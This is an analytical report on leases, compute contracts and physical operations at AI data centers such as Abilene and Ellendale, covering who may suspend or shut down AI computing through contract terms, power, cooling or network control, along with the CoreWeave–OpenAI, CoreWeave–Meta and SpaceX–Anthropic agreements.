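Oracle's lease at Abilene is not public. CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale is a reasonable guide to what such a lease contains, because CoreWeave also rents a purpose-built building and fills it with its own chips. Oracle is much larger and probably obtained terms at least as good. In the public copy of CoreWeave's lease, Applied Digital blacked out many figures and left out the schedules, which contain some of the most important details.

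In a build-to-suit lease, the tenant signs before the building is finished and the landlord builds it to the tenant's needs. CoreWeave's building has six data halls of 25 megawatts each, and rent for each hall begins when that hall is ready. The handover notice includes a letter from an outside firm confirming that the hall's equipment has passed its tests. CoreWeave may enter a hall somewhat earlier to inspect it and start its own work.

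If the landlord delivers a hall late, CoreWeave gets nothing for a short grace period, then a credit for each further day, which it deducts from its first rent. If the delay goes past a final date, it may cancel the lease. The lease gives it no other remedy for late delivery, so it could not sue for the income its chips would have earned. A slow builder can therefore leave a tenant's machines idle for months and owe only a known, limited amount.

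Once a hall is ready, the rent depends on the power CoreWeave has reserved, so running the hall at half load lowers only the electricity bill. CoreWeave must pay the rent in full except where the lease allows deductions. Applied Digital valued an earlier lease for another 150-megawatt building at about $4 billion over roughly 15 years, or some $267 million a year.

CoreWeave may end the lease early for any reason, but it must first pay all the base rent due for the rest of the term. The landlord therefore doesn't depend financially on the chips running, as long as CoreWeave can pay. CoreWeave has a strong reason to use the building or find someone who will.

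### Power, cooling and service credits

At Ellendale the landlord has to maintain the liquid cooling, the backup power and the units that distribute electricity to the racks, so its staff or contractors work on equipment that could stop the servers. The landlord also promises not to do anything that would reduce the supply of electricity or water it owes CoreWeave. If it switched off a hall to win a dispute, it would almost certainly break the lease.

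CoreWeave's usual compensation for an outage is a service credit, which reduces what it owes when the landlord misses an agreed standard. Applied Digital told investors that its earlier Ellendale leases contain such credits. The amounts are private, but a credit is normally a fraction of the rent, while the tenant may lose the earnings from chips that cost far more than the building. The 2025 lease also rules out claims for lost profit. Credits give the landlord some reason to restore cooling quickly, but they don't enable CoreWeave to restore it itself.

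A self-help clause typically lets a tenant carry out a repair that the landlord has neglected and charge the landlord for it. CoreWeave's lease has a clause with that title, but Applied Digital blacked out the text. Without such a right, CoreWeave would have to give notice and wait for the landlord to act. If the landlord still failed to fix the problem, CoreWeave could end the lease, but it would then have no building for its chips.

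If the utility agrees, CoreWeave can reduce one risk in advance by taking over the landlord's electricity contract or signing its own. Oracle's subsidiary has that arrangement at Saline. The landlord would still look after the breakers and pumps inside the building.

The network also passes through rooms that the landlord manages. CoreWeave chooses its own telecommunications companies, and the landlord must let them bring cables into the building. But CoreWeave has to order the connections between its equipment and theirs through the landlord. Unplugging those cables would cut users off from the servers, though the servers would keep running.

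### Entry, locks and eviction

The lease gives CoreWeave access to its halls at all hours and a right of quiet enjoyment. The landlord also needs to enter, at least to service the cooling, but the clause on its entry is blacked out. Leases of this kind usually allow entry for maintenance, inspections and emergencies, often with an escort from the tenant. Elsewhere in the lease, the landlord keeps various rights over the building, provided that using them does not adversely affect CoreWeave's access or use.

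If CoreWeave pays late, the landlord must send written notice and allow a fixed number of business days for payment before it can end the lease. CoreWeave has longer to fix most other breaches, and may take longer still if it has started to fix them. Breaking a house rule counts as a default only if the rule is one of seven marked "Critical to Operations". After a default, the landlord may end the lease by lawful means and claim damages. The main body of the lease does not expressly let the landlord cut the power first to collect rent, though a redacted passage or a missing schedule might.

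State law fills gaps in a lease. The Texas Property Code lets a commercial landlord change the locks on a tenant who is behind on rent and keep the new key until the tenant pays. A lease can override that rule, and a tenant with billions of dollars of chips inside would surely insist that it do so. The code also bars a landlord from interrupting utility service that the tenant pays for directly, except for repairs, construction or an emergency. A tenant with its own electricity contract is therefore better protected against a shutoff than one that pays its landlord for power.

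Changing the locks would not by itself stop the computing. Oracle and OpenAI could still send work to the servers remotely, and the data halls would keep running until enough parts had failed that someone needed to go in.

The Ellendale landlord has also given up its lien, the right some landlords have to hold a tenant's goods against unpaid rent. It may not keep CoreWeave's property, including the chips, as security, although it could still enforce a court judgment against that property. CoreWeave must remove its equipment when the lease ends. The landlord may dispose of anything left behind for 30 days after a written warning.

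The landlord can also end the lease after a fire or similar disaster if it expects repairs to take more than 180 days. It must then give CoreWeave at least 60 days to move out. CoreWeave has a similar right if the damage has cut its available power below 90 percent of the contracted amount and repairs would take more than 180 days. After such damage, a landlord might be tempted to end the lease if rents have risen.

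### Subletting, sale and renewal

CoreWeave generally needs its landlord's consent to sublet a hall or transfer the lease, and the landlord may not refuse unreasonably. The lease lets CoreWeave take in colocation customers, who install their own machines in its space, without asking. These customers do not get a lease of their own or more rights against the landlord than CoreWeave has. OpenAI's position at Abilene is presumably weaker than a colocation customer's, because the machines there belong to Oracle.

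The tenant has some say over who owns the building. Applied Digital's subsidiary needs CoreWeave's approval to sell it or to let half of its own voting shares change hands. It doesn't need approval if the buyer is not a competitor of CoreWeave, has enough money, and has or hires an operator with comparable experience, including with liquid cooling. The lease also calls for non-disturbance agreements with lenders and with the owner of the land. If Oracle has similar terms, Blue Owl and its partners would need its approval to sell Abilene to Amazon.

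Renewal rights let a tenant stay after the first term. CoreWeave has three renewal options of five years each, but it must renew all its halls together and cannot renew while in default. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) describes a lease by the cryptocurrency miner Hut 8 that also has three five-year options. The lease is worth at least $9.8 billion over the first 15 years, and up to $25.1 billion if the tenant uses all three extensions. It would bring in an average of about $1 billion a year during the extensions, compared with about $650 million a year before them.

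An expansion option gives a tenant a right to more space, usually on terms set in advance. Galaxy (2025) announced in April that CoreWeave had used its first option at Helios to add about 260 megawatts to its original 133, on substantially similar terms. Fluidstack also used an expansion option for one of its Lake Mariner leases, according to Cooley. A landlord that has granted such an option can't offer the space to anyone else until the option lapses.

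### Control for accountants

Companies that follow US accounting rules use a standard called ASC 842 to decide whether a contract contains a lease. It does if the contract gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. The customer controls the use if it has the right to substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and the right to direct its use. If there is a lease, the customer normally records both the right to use the property and the duty to pay for it on its balance sheet.

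An asset is identified if the contract specifies it, even implicitly, and the supplier has no real right to replace it with another. Oracle's lease covers eight particular buildings that the venture could not swap for others. Oracle also gets essentially all the benefits of using them, because it leases the whole campus and collects the income from the servers there.

Directing the use of an asset means deciding how and for what purpose it is used throughout the period. Oracle appears to choose which servers go into the halls and which customers they serve, within the limits of the building's design. It has probably agreed to stay within a maximum power load and follow safety rules, but under the standard such limits protect the owner and do not count against the tenant. Based on what is known, Oracle's contract almost certainly contains a lease.

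This doesn't prove that Oracle can switch the site off. ASC 842 distinguishes the right to decide how and for what purpose an asset is used from the right to operate and maintain it. Crusoe's technicians can therefore run every pump and breaker at Abilene while Oracle has control in the accounting sense. Oracle can stop its own servers because it has the passwords, and it would have them even if the contract were not accounted for as a lease.

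The accounts can mislead in the other direction too. A tenant normally records a lease only when the landlord makes the property available, so a building still under construction may be missing from Oracle's balance sheet even though Oracle has already signed the lease and the venture can't lease the building to anyone else.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

Oracle and OpenAI had discussed enlarging Abilene from 1.2 gigawatts to about 2. On 6 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that they had dropped the plan after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Its unnamed sources said that Meta was considering leasing the site from Crusoe and that Nvidia had helped bring the two together. Nvidia had an interest in finding a tenant that would fill the halls with its chips, and it reportedly paid a $150 million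 deposit. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the money reserved the land or only showed that Nvidia was serious.

Oracle replied on 9 March in a statement that Tom's Hardware reproduced. It called the reports "false and incorrect", said it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", and said it had completed leasing for the further 4.5 gigawatts it had promised OpenAI. A separate article by Tom's Hardware (2026) pointed out that none of this addressed whether Oracle had given up the expansion. The next day Oracle again defended the existing campus, denying that the planned capacity at Abilene was late and saying its data centers could accommodate several generations of hardware, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Says Flagship Data Center Expansion On Track*.

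Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, quotes him and adds that OpenAI had more than half a dozen other sites under development. Stocktwits cites a CNBC report that OpenAI no longer wanted to fund the expansion.

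These accounts conflict less than the angry tone of Oracle's reply suggests. Katti confirmed that OpenAI had turned the expansion down, and Oracle never directly denied it. Neither account establishes how much financing mattered. Gardizy reported in *JPMorgan to Lend More Than $7 Billion For OpenAI Data Center* that the second JPMorgan loan had fully funded the original project. More buildings would have needed new loans, and Oracle reportedly already had more than $100 billion of debt. OpenAI may have preferred other sites for its own reasons, or expensive financing may have made Abilene less attractive, but the published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

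The site went to Microsoft, not Meta. On 24 March, Shih (2026), in *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre in Abilene*, noted reports that Microsoft would lease 700 megawatts from Crusoe. Three days later, Crusoe (2026) announced two buildings for Microsoft, each with 336 megawatts for computing equipment, for a total of 672 megawatts, close to the reported figure. The new campus will have its own 900-megawatt power plant, which accounts for the rise in the whole site's planned capacity to 2.1 gigawatts. Crusoe expected the first building to have power in mid-2027.

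No tenant had leased the space, so Crusoe could talk to Meta and announce a deal with Microsoft within three weeks of Bloomberg's report. Lancium and the project's lenders may still have had to agree. If Oracle had an expansion option like CoreWeave's at Helios, it either let the option lapse or gave it up. OpenAI's wishes mattered only while it or Oracle was willing to sign a lease.

A tenant like Oracle may not be able to choose its neighbours. Oracle's lease on the eight existing buildings continued, and Crusoe kept working on the last six buildings for Oracle and OpenAI while it prepared the neighbouring land for Microsoft. CoreWeave's landlord at Ellendale may take other tenants on the property as long as they do not adversely affect CoreWeave's access or use, but it has promised not to name the building after a CoreWeave competitor.

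## Running the plant: cooling, access and physical shutdown

A data center's plant is the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps its servers running. The people who run it can stop the servers without touching them. At Abilene, job advertisements suggest that Oracle's own staff do much of this work. Earlier, in 2024, Crusoe's lawyers at Paul Hastings wrote that Crusoe managed the first two buildings, but neither had opened by then.

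### Who runs the equipment

In June 2025, the month the first Nvidia racks arrived, Oracle was looking for someone to run the plant at Abilene day to day. The job, advertised as *Chief Data Center Building Engineer*, covers the switchgear, backup generators, chillers, pumps and uninterruptible power supplies, which are batteries that carry the servers through a short power failure. The engineer would also manage a team of technicians and make sure every shift had enough of them. Oracle has advertised a more junior job, *Data Center Critical Facilities Technician*, for someone to work a rotating shift, maintain the building's systems and respond to emergencies. It has also sought a manager in Abilene to oversee power and cooling at several data centers and direct the response when something fails.

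Crusoe claims a larger role than these advertisements imply. It tells applicants in *Senior Manager, Facilities Remote Operations Center* (2026) that it designs, builds and operates campuses "like Stargate in Abilene". The job is at a Dallas center whose staff monitor the electrical, cooling and fire systems of Crusoe's data centers around the clock and alert on-site teams to problems. The listed duties don't include operating pumps or breakers from Dallas.

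Crusoe has technicians at Abilene, and they probably run the on-site gas plant. Its advertisement *Operations & Maintenance Technician I* is for a job there in the company's power infrastructure department, and *Operations & Maintenance Technician*, a repost of a similar advertisement, places the work at a power facility. Both advertisements are undated, though, and could refer to the power plant that Crusoe is building next door for Microsoft.

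Crusoe hires the person who runs the plant at its own 20-megawatt data center in Shakopee, Minnesota, as its job posting *Senior Manager, Data Center Facility Operations* shows. Oracle advertised the equivalent job at Abilene, and Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner* names Oracle as the company that would operate the data center there.

Blue Owl tells investors that it uses triple net leases for its data centers. Under such a lease, the tenant pays for repairs, maintenance, insurance and property tax, according to Blue Owl's *Real Estate*. If Oracle has this type of lease, it pays to maintain the plant and has good reason to want its own people running it, though it could also pay Crusoe to do the work.

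Responsibility for cooling and power equipment varies at other campuses. CoreWeave's landlord at Ellendale maintains the cooling and backup power. Fluidstack, which rents its buildings at Lake Mariner, hires its own operators for switchgear and generators, as *Staff Electrical Operator* shows. At another Texas campus, in Shackelford County, Oracle's *Facilities Operations Manager* puts an Oracle manager in charge of the chillers, pumps and units that distribute coolant to the racks.

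Job advertisements are weak evidence of which equipment a site has. Oracle's advertisement for a chief engineer at Abilene lists cooling towers, which cool water by letting some of it evaporate, but Lockwood notes that the campus uses dry cooling, in which fans blow outdoor air over closed coils. Oracle may have copied a standard list. The advertisements do suggest that Oracle runs at least part of the plant, because it probably wouldn't hire an engineer, shift technicians and a manager for the plant if Crusoe ran all of it.

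The most likely arrangement is that Oracle runs most of the plant inside the finished buildings, while Crusoe runs the power station, monitors equipment remotely and looks after buildings still under construction. Oracle would then be the main facility operator as well as the tenant and compute supplier, and Crusoe would have less physical control than its part-ownership of the buildings might suggest.

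### Doors, servers and cables

Less is public about who controls access to the buildings. Oracle's *Data Center Technician/Lead* (2025) requires technicians at Abilene to let Oracle process their biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, for access control. That doesn't establish whether Oracle, Crusoe or a security contractor runs the system. In leased data centers, the landlord commonly guards the fence and the main entrance, and the tenant decides who may enter its halls. If Abilene works this way, OpenAI's employees need Oracle's permission to enter the halls.

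Turning technicians away, like changing the locks, would stop only repairs, but a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips needs repairs every day.

Oracle handles those repairs. Its technicians work on site day and night, fixing old racks and installing new ones. They connect the new racks, power them up and pass the servers to another Oracle team that prepares them for use. Neither Crusoe nor OpenAI appears to take part in this work.

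Oracle's technicians also repair the network equipment. Crusoe designed the campus so all eight buildings could share a single network. This could let OpenAI spread one training job across several buildings, but a fault in one could then interrupt work in the others. Oracle presumably manages the network as part of its cloud, and telecommunications companies run the lines that leave the campus.

### How the machines stop

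A server that loses electricity stops almost at once, because its power supply stores only enough energy for a fraction of a second. Batteries normally power the servers until generators start. The cooling pumps need backup power too, since servers running on batteries still produce heat. Chips that get too hot slow down and then switch off to avoid damage.

Servers that lose their network connection stay on, but they may be unable to do useful work. The chips in a large training job constantly exchange results, so the whole job usually stalls when some of them disconnect. If only the lines leaving the campus fail, a training job could continue for some time, but people using ChatGPT would need servers at another site.

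Oracle can also switch servers off remotely through the server management system, the software and small control computers that start, restart and stop machines. The supplier normally keeps this ability even with a bare metal service. If the management system failed, running jobs would usually continue, but Oracle would struggle to restart any server that crashed.

The times below are typical of large data centers and are not measurements from Abilene.

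| What fails | Effect on the servers | Typical time | Who works there at Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, without batteries | They switch off | Under a second | AEP Texas and Lancium outside the buildings; probably Oracle inside |
| Power, with batteries but no generators | They run until the batteries are empty | Minutes | The same companies |
| Pumps that move coolant past the chips | They slow down, then switch off | Seconds to a few minutes | Probably Oracle |
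| Outdoor cooling, with the pumps still running | They slow down, then switch off | Minutes, or longer with more water | Probably Oracle, with Crusoe monitoring |
| Network between servers | They stay on, but large jobs stall | Seconds to minutes | Oracle |
| Lines leaving the campus | They stay on, but outside users lose access | Immediate | Telecommunications companies and Oracle |
| Server management | Running jobs continue, but crashed servers stay down | Hours to days before it matters much | Oracle |

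In an orderly stop, the people running the plant warn OpenAI first. OpenAI's software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, and then ends the job. The job can later resume from the checkpoint with very little work lost. Oracle then shuts down the servers. The pumps keep running until the water has carried away the remaining heat, and technicians open the breakers only after that.

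An abrupt stop leaves no time for a checkpoint, so the job loses everything it has done since the last one. The stop can also damage equipment, and technicians may have to check many servers before restarting them. Whether a stop is orderly depends mostly on how much warning there is. A planned repair may come with days of notice and a failing chiller with a few minutes, while a breaker that trips where there are no batteries gives no warning.

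OpenAI can stop its own jobs in an orderly way without help from anyone at the plant. If a shutdown starts with the building, however, an orderly stop requires whoever runs the plant to cooperate with OpenAI, or at least warn it.

### How fast the water warms

A simple formula gives a sense of how little time a cooling failure allows. If nothing removes heat from the water that cools a rack, the water warms at the rate

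dT/dt = P / (m c)

where P is the heat the rack produces, m is the mass of the water, and c is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of water by one degree, about 4,186 joules. As an illustration, take a rack that produces 130 kilowatts of heat and has 200 kilograms of water in its loop:

130,000 / (200 × 4,186) ≈ 0.16 °C per second

At that rate the water would be 20 °C warmer in just over two minutes.

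The figure of 130 kilowatts per rack is realistic for Abilene. Epoch AI lists 824 megawatts for computing equipment there, and Oracle planned to buy roughly 400,000 chips, which works out to about 2 kilowatts per chip. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks holds 72 chips, so that comes to nearly 150 kilowatts per rack, some of which goes to network and storage equipment elsewhere in the hall.

The 200 kilograms of water per rack is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 50 kilograms, the temperature would rise four times as fast. With 1,000 kilograms, it would rise by about 0.03 °C per second, and a 20 °C rise would take almost 11 minutes. Limiting the rise to 20 °C over an hour would require about 5.6 tonnes per rack, so a large reserve of water can give technicians time to react but can't replace the cooling.

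The formula leaves out several things that would slow the warming. Pipes and metal parts absorb some heat, and warm pipes lose a little to the room. Crusoe designed the buildings for both liquid and air cooling, so the water doesn't carry all the heat. The chips also produce less heat as they slow down.

The calculation can also understate the danger because it assumes that the pumps keep running and mix all the water evenly. If the pumps stop, the chips heat only the small amount of water next to them and may have to shut down within seconds, even though the rest of the loop is still cool.

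### The winter outage

Winter weather disrupted liquid cooling at Abilene early in 2026 and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled as firm can't reach terms*, which relays a March report by Bloomberg.

"Several buildings" is puzzling because only two were running that March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Converge Digest later reported the same number, citing Crusoe. Bloomberg's sources may have included buildings where Oracle was still installing and testing servers. If they meant only the two that were running, the weather stopped all computing on the campus.

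Neither company has publicly explained what failed. Winter weather can freeze water in outdoor pipes or stop fans and valves from working, but the published accounts give no detail beyond "liquid cooling" and don't mention whether OpenAI had time to save its work. Chips overheat so quickly that servers can shut down within minutes, but technicians may then need days to repair pipes, check for leaks and restart thousands of machines in stages, which makes the length of the outage less surprising.

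The outage reportedly strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* names OpenAI instead of Oracle. That is probably a mistake, because Tom's Hardware and the Russian site ServerNews both draw on the same Bloomberg report and name Oracle. Oracle would also have more reason to complain, because it rents the buildings and OpenAI apparently has no contract with Crusoe.

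Crusoe responded that it was working closely with Oracle to build one of the world's largest AI factories, according to a statement quoted by ServerNews. A few days later, Oracle said the two companies were "operating in lockstep." Neither statement shows who was responsible. Crusoe could have been at fault for the cooling system's design or construction even if Oracle's staff were running it. If Crusoe's staff were running it, they may have made a mistake, or the weather may have been worse than the equipment could handle.

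Whoever was at fault, the cooling failure stopped computing that Oracle and OpenAI presumably wanted to continue. OpenAI could move some work to other sites, but it had no staff at Abilene who could repair the cooling. Oracle had technicians there but still could not get the buildings running again for days.

The outage is much weaker evidence about a deliberate shutdown. Everyone wanted the buildings running again, so technicians from both companies could repair them together. A company that wanted to keep the buildings off would have to do so while Oracle's technicians were on site trying to restart them.

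## The compute contract: when a supplier may suspend or end service

Oracle can switch off OpenAI's servers at Abilene remotely, but its contract with OpenAI determines whether it may do so, and the companies have not published that contract. They have announced that Oracle is to supply 4.5 gigawatts in addition to Abilene, and OpenAI said in September 2025 that the partnership was worth more than $300 billion over five years. Their announcements don't cover when Oracle may suspend service, how much warning it must give or what OpenAI would owe if the contract ended early.

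Oracle's standard cloud terms let it suspend service if it believes a customer is breaking the law, putting Oracle's systems at risk or violating its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with its machines. OpenAI almost certainly negotiated its own terms, so the standard ones show only where Oracle usually starts negotiations.

OpenAI's contract with a different supplier, CoreWeave, is public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the *Master Services Agreement* on 7 May 2025, and CoreWeave filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. It covers a bare metal service, so OpenAI controls the software and CoreWeave controls the machines. CoreWeave blacked out many of the numbers. Each order has its own confidential form, which overrides the main agreement if the two conflict. The agreement is a good guide to what OpenAI asks of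 a supplier, but Oracle is much larger than CoreWeave and may have kept more freedom to suspend service.

### When CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI

Under section 2(d) of its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave may not suspend service "at any time for any reason" unless the agreement expressly allows it. The section itself allows temporary suspension in four situations: a legal order, a regulator's demand, an agreed outage and force majeure.

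A law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction is grounds for suspension only if it expressly requires CoreWeave to suspend the service. A subpoena for records or an informal police request would not be enough. If OpenAI wants to challenge the order, CoreWeave must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests.

A regulator's demand must be legally binding, and the regulator must have authority over CoreWeave or one of its affiliates. An agency with power only over OpenAI would have to order OpenAI itself to stop, or ask a court for an injunction against CoreWeave. CoreWeave must help OpenAI deal with whatever prompted the demand, but section 2(d) doesn't require it to help OpenAI fight the demand.

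Both companies must agree to planned outages. CoreWeave must give at least five business days' notice of routine maintenance and 24 hours' notice of critical work. It has no general right to shut down servers for an emergency repair without warning. If a coolant leak forced an immediate shutdown, CoreWeave would have to show that the leak was force majeure or treat the outage as a failure to meet its service targets.

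Force majeure covers events such as natural disasters, war, pandemics, power cuts and government restrictions. CoreWeave can rely on it only if the event was beyond its control, did not result from its own negligence and could not reasonably be worked around. A regional blackout might qualify, but one that CoreWeave's backup generators should have covered probably would not. CoreWeave must report the event within 24 hours. If the outage lasts 30 consecutive days, OpenAI, but not CoreWeave, may cancel the affected order. OpenAI may then recover any fees it prepaid for service it did not receive.

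Whatever the cause of a suspension, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI about it immediately, unless the law forbids that, and share what it knows. It must use its best efforts to restore the service, and the suspension may last only as long as the cause requires. If the cause is a legal order, CoreWeave may suspend only what the order requires, so an injunction that covered one data center would not let it switch off another.

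OpenAI generally pays nothing for suspended service until it resumes. The exception is a suspension caused by a legal order or regulator's demand that results solely from OpenAI's breach of the agreement. If CoreWeave contributed to the problem, OpenAI would still owe nothing. In most cases, then, CoreWeave loses the income while it may still owe rent on the building and payments on the chips, which gives it a strong reason to restore service.

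OpenAI can also ask CoreWeave to suspend the service. Section 2(d) refers to security standards for this, which CoreWeave did not include in the public copy. Such a request could be useful if an intruder had taken over OpenAI's account and OpenAI could no longer stop its own jobs.

### Unpaid bills

Section 2(d) makes a further exception to the ban on suspension for section 11(a), which lets CoreWeave suspend service over unpaid bills. Nonpayment is the only commercial reason for which the main agreement lets CoreWeave stop OpenAI's work on its own initiative.

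Before CoreWeave can disable the service over unpaid fees, it must send OpenAI a notice and give it time to pay. CoreWeave blacked out the length of that period. It can disable the service only over fees that OpenAI does not dispute in good faith. If OpenAI receives a bill for $100 million and honestly believes that CoreWeave has overcharged it by $10 million, it can pay the other $90 million, and CoreWeave can't suspend the service over the rest. But OpenAI may not deduct money from the bill that it thinks CoreWeave owes it for something else.

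OpenAI doesn't pay for service lost to a suspension either. It still owes the old debt, plus interest and collection costs, but CoreWeave earns nothing new from the idle machines. Suspension would therefore be more useful to CoreWeave as a threat than as a lasting measure. To rent the machines to another customer, CoreWeave would have to terminate the contract, or at least the order that covers them.

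OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave in writing if it cannot pay its bills or expects to become unable to within the next four months. The two companies could then renegotiate long before CoreWeave had any right to suspend or end service.

### Illegal use and broken rules

CoreWeave has given up the right, which many cloud suppliers keep, to terminate the agreement if OpenAI or its users break the law on CoreWeave's servers or breach the acceptable use policy. Section 9(c) limits CoreWeave to an indemnity, which is OpenAI's promise to cover the cost of claims that others bring against CoreWeave. The usual limit on damages does not apply to that promise, so OpenAI could owe a very large sum, but it would still have the use of the servers.

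The rest of the agreement fits this choice. Section 3(a) lists documents whose violation counts as a material breach, including the maintenance policy and the data processing agreement but not the acceptable use policy. CoreWeave also has little chance of noticing misuse. It may collect figures such as uptime, error rates and how heavily OpenAI uses the machines, but it may not look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it. It has neither a duty nor a right to check whether that data is subject to particular legal requirements.

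The public copy does not include the acceptable use policy, which takes precedence over the main agreement if the two conflict. A suspension right in the policy could therefore undermine section 2(d). That seems unlikely, since OpenAI's lawyers took care to rule out termination for the same conduct.

If a criminal used one of OpenAI's models to attack a hospital, CoreWeave would need a court order or a binding demand from a regulator to shut the model down without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could act sooner by stopping its own jobs or asking CoreWeave to stop them. This arrangement is defensible because a supplier that sees very little of what its customer does is badly placed to judge it. The disadvantage is that CoreWeave might learn of serious harm from the news and still have to wait for a court or regulator to act.

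### How the OpenAI contract can end

Either company may terminate the agreement if the other commits a material breach and does not fix it within a set number of days after written notice, a number CoreWeave blacked out. The company at fault gets a longer period if it has started to fix the problem and could finish within that period, but OpenAI gets no extension for unpaid fees. Either company may also terminate if the other faces a bankruptcy petition, although bankruptcy law may prevent this.

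After termination, CoreWeave must keep the machines available for a transition period and give at least two weeks' written notice of when that period ends. OpenAI pays the normal fees during the transition, and would use the time to copy its data and models to another supplier. If CoreWeave terminated because OpenAI had not paid, it must still provide the service, but on a condition that CoreWeave blacked out, perhaps payment in advance.

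CoreWeave may then sell the servers or set them up for a new customer, once it has removed OpenAI's technology. It must use its best efforts to do so, because whatever it earns reduces what OpenAI owes. Someone else would probably be using the chips fairly soon. If OpenAI thinks CoreWeave isn't trying hard enough, the two chief executives have to agree on how much effort is appropriate.

### What Meta agreed to

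Meta signed a *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave in December 2023, about 17 months before OpenAI did. The two agreements share many clauses, but Meta's is much more favorable to CoreWeave.

| Point | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | No suspension except on listed grounds | CoreWeave may suspend at its "sole discretion" on listed grounds |
| Emergency maintenance | No general right to suspend | A ground for suspension |
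| Threat to CoreWeave's systems | OpenAI can request a suspension | A ground for suspension |
| Legal orders | The order must expressly require a suspension | An order or official request must require it |
| Unpaid bills | Undisputed bills only, after notice and time to pay | Any late payment |
| Breach of the acceptable use policy | An indemnity, but no termination | A breach, which allows termination if it is material and Meta doesn't fix it |
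| Fees during force majeure | Stop at once | Stop only after a set period |
| After CoreWeave terminates | Service continues for a transition period | No transition period |

CoreWeave may suspend Meta's service only on one of the grounds in the clause, but "sole discretion" lets it decide whether that ground exists, and it owes Meta nothing if it stops the service on that basis. It must warn Meta before it complies with a legal order, as far as the law allows, so that Meta can go to court. The clause requires no such warning before emergency maintenance or a response to a security threat.

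The right to suspend service for security reasons is probably the most important difference. If software on Meta's machines began attacking CoreWeave's network, CoreWeave could cut Meta off within minutes and explain afterwards. If this happened on OpenAI's machines, CoreWeave would have to ask OpenAI to stop the software or request a suspension, and could go to court if OpenAI refused. CoreWeave might act first anyway and argue that it had no alternative, but the main agreement doesn't clearly protect it.

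Meta also has less protection in billing matters. CoreWeave may suspend Meta's account for a late payment or even for failing to update its billing details, though it must give written notice before it shuts down running machines over an overdue bill. If Meta pays late too many times within a set period, CoreWeave may terminate without giving it another chance. Meta would then owe the fees for the rest of every order, minus what CoreWeave earned by selling the servers or renting them out again.

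Meta's agreement contains one ground for termination that the main text of OpenAI's does not. Either Meta or CoreWeave may end the agreement if one of its direct competitors buys the other. Meta could use this if a cloud company that competes with it bought CoreWeave.

OpenAI may have won better terms because CoreWeave badly wanted its business, or CoreWeave may have become more willing to give up these rights as customers placed larger orders. Meta may also have improved its position since 2023, because its order forms override the main agreement too. The comparison still shows how much these contracts can vary, even with the same supplier. We can't assume that Oracle has accepted either version.

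### SpaceX and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents chips from SpaceX, a competitor since it bought Elon Musk's xAI early in 2026. The purchase included two large computing sites, Colossus 1 and Colossus II. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and it later extended the arrangement to Colossus II. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the company as the owner and operator of both sites. SpaceX therefore does not depend on a separate developer to run the buildings, whereas Oracle may partly depend on one at Abilene.

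SpaceX can end the service without claiming that Anthropic did anything wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the terms from SpaceX's original prospectus of 20 May. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months, and either party could terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments over the three years, but because of the notice clause, neither company was committed for anything close to that long.

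Musk then described the deal on X as a "180-day lease" with 90 days' notice after that. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* pointed out that the prospectus had not mentioned such a lease. According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, SpaceX soon amended the prospectus to say that either party could give 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period".

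Musk's version and the amended filing agree only if his 180 days include the notice period. If the three months ran from 3 May, when the companies signed, either could have given notice in early August and ended the service around 1 November. If Musk's post is read literally, the service could not have ended before late January 2027. The filing is better evidence because SpaceX is legally responsible for its accuracy, while a post on X may be loosely worded.

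The companies have since changed the terms. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) summarises Anthropic's own prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either company may terminate the agreement concerned by giving 90 days' written notice. Infobae calculates that the service could end from late April under one set of terms and late June under the other. Anthropic kept the same terms in an amended prospectus of 10 November.

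| Source of the terms | First notice possible | Earliest end of service |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's first prospectus, May 2026 | No waiting period mentioned | 90 days after notice |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June 2026 | After three months | About 1 November 2026, counting from signature |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | January and March 2027 | Late April and late June 2027 |

The payments have grown too. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, expected in December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion by the end of the agreements in 2029. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* stresses that the $120.5 billion is a ceiling. If either company gave notice at the first opportunity under every agreement, Anthropic would pay at most about $18.6 billion for the first six months of 2027, less than a sixth of the ceiling.

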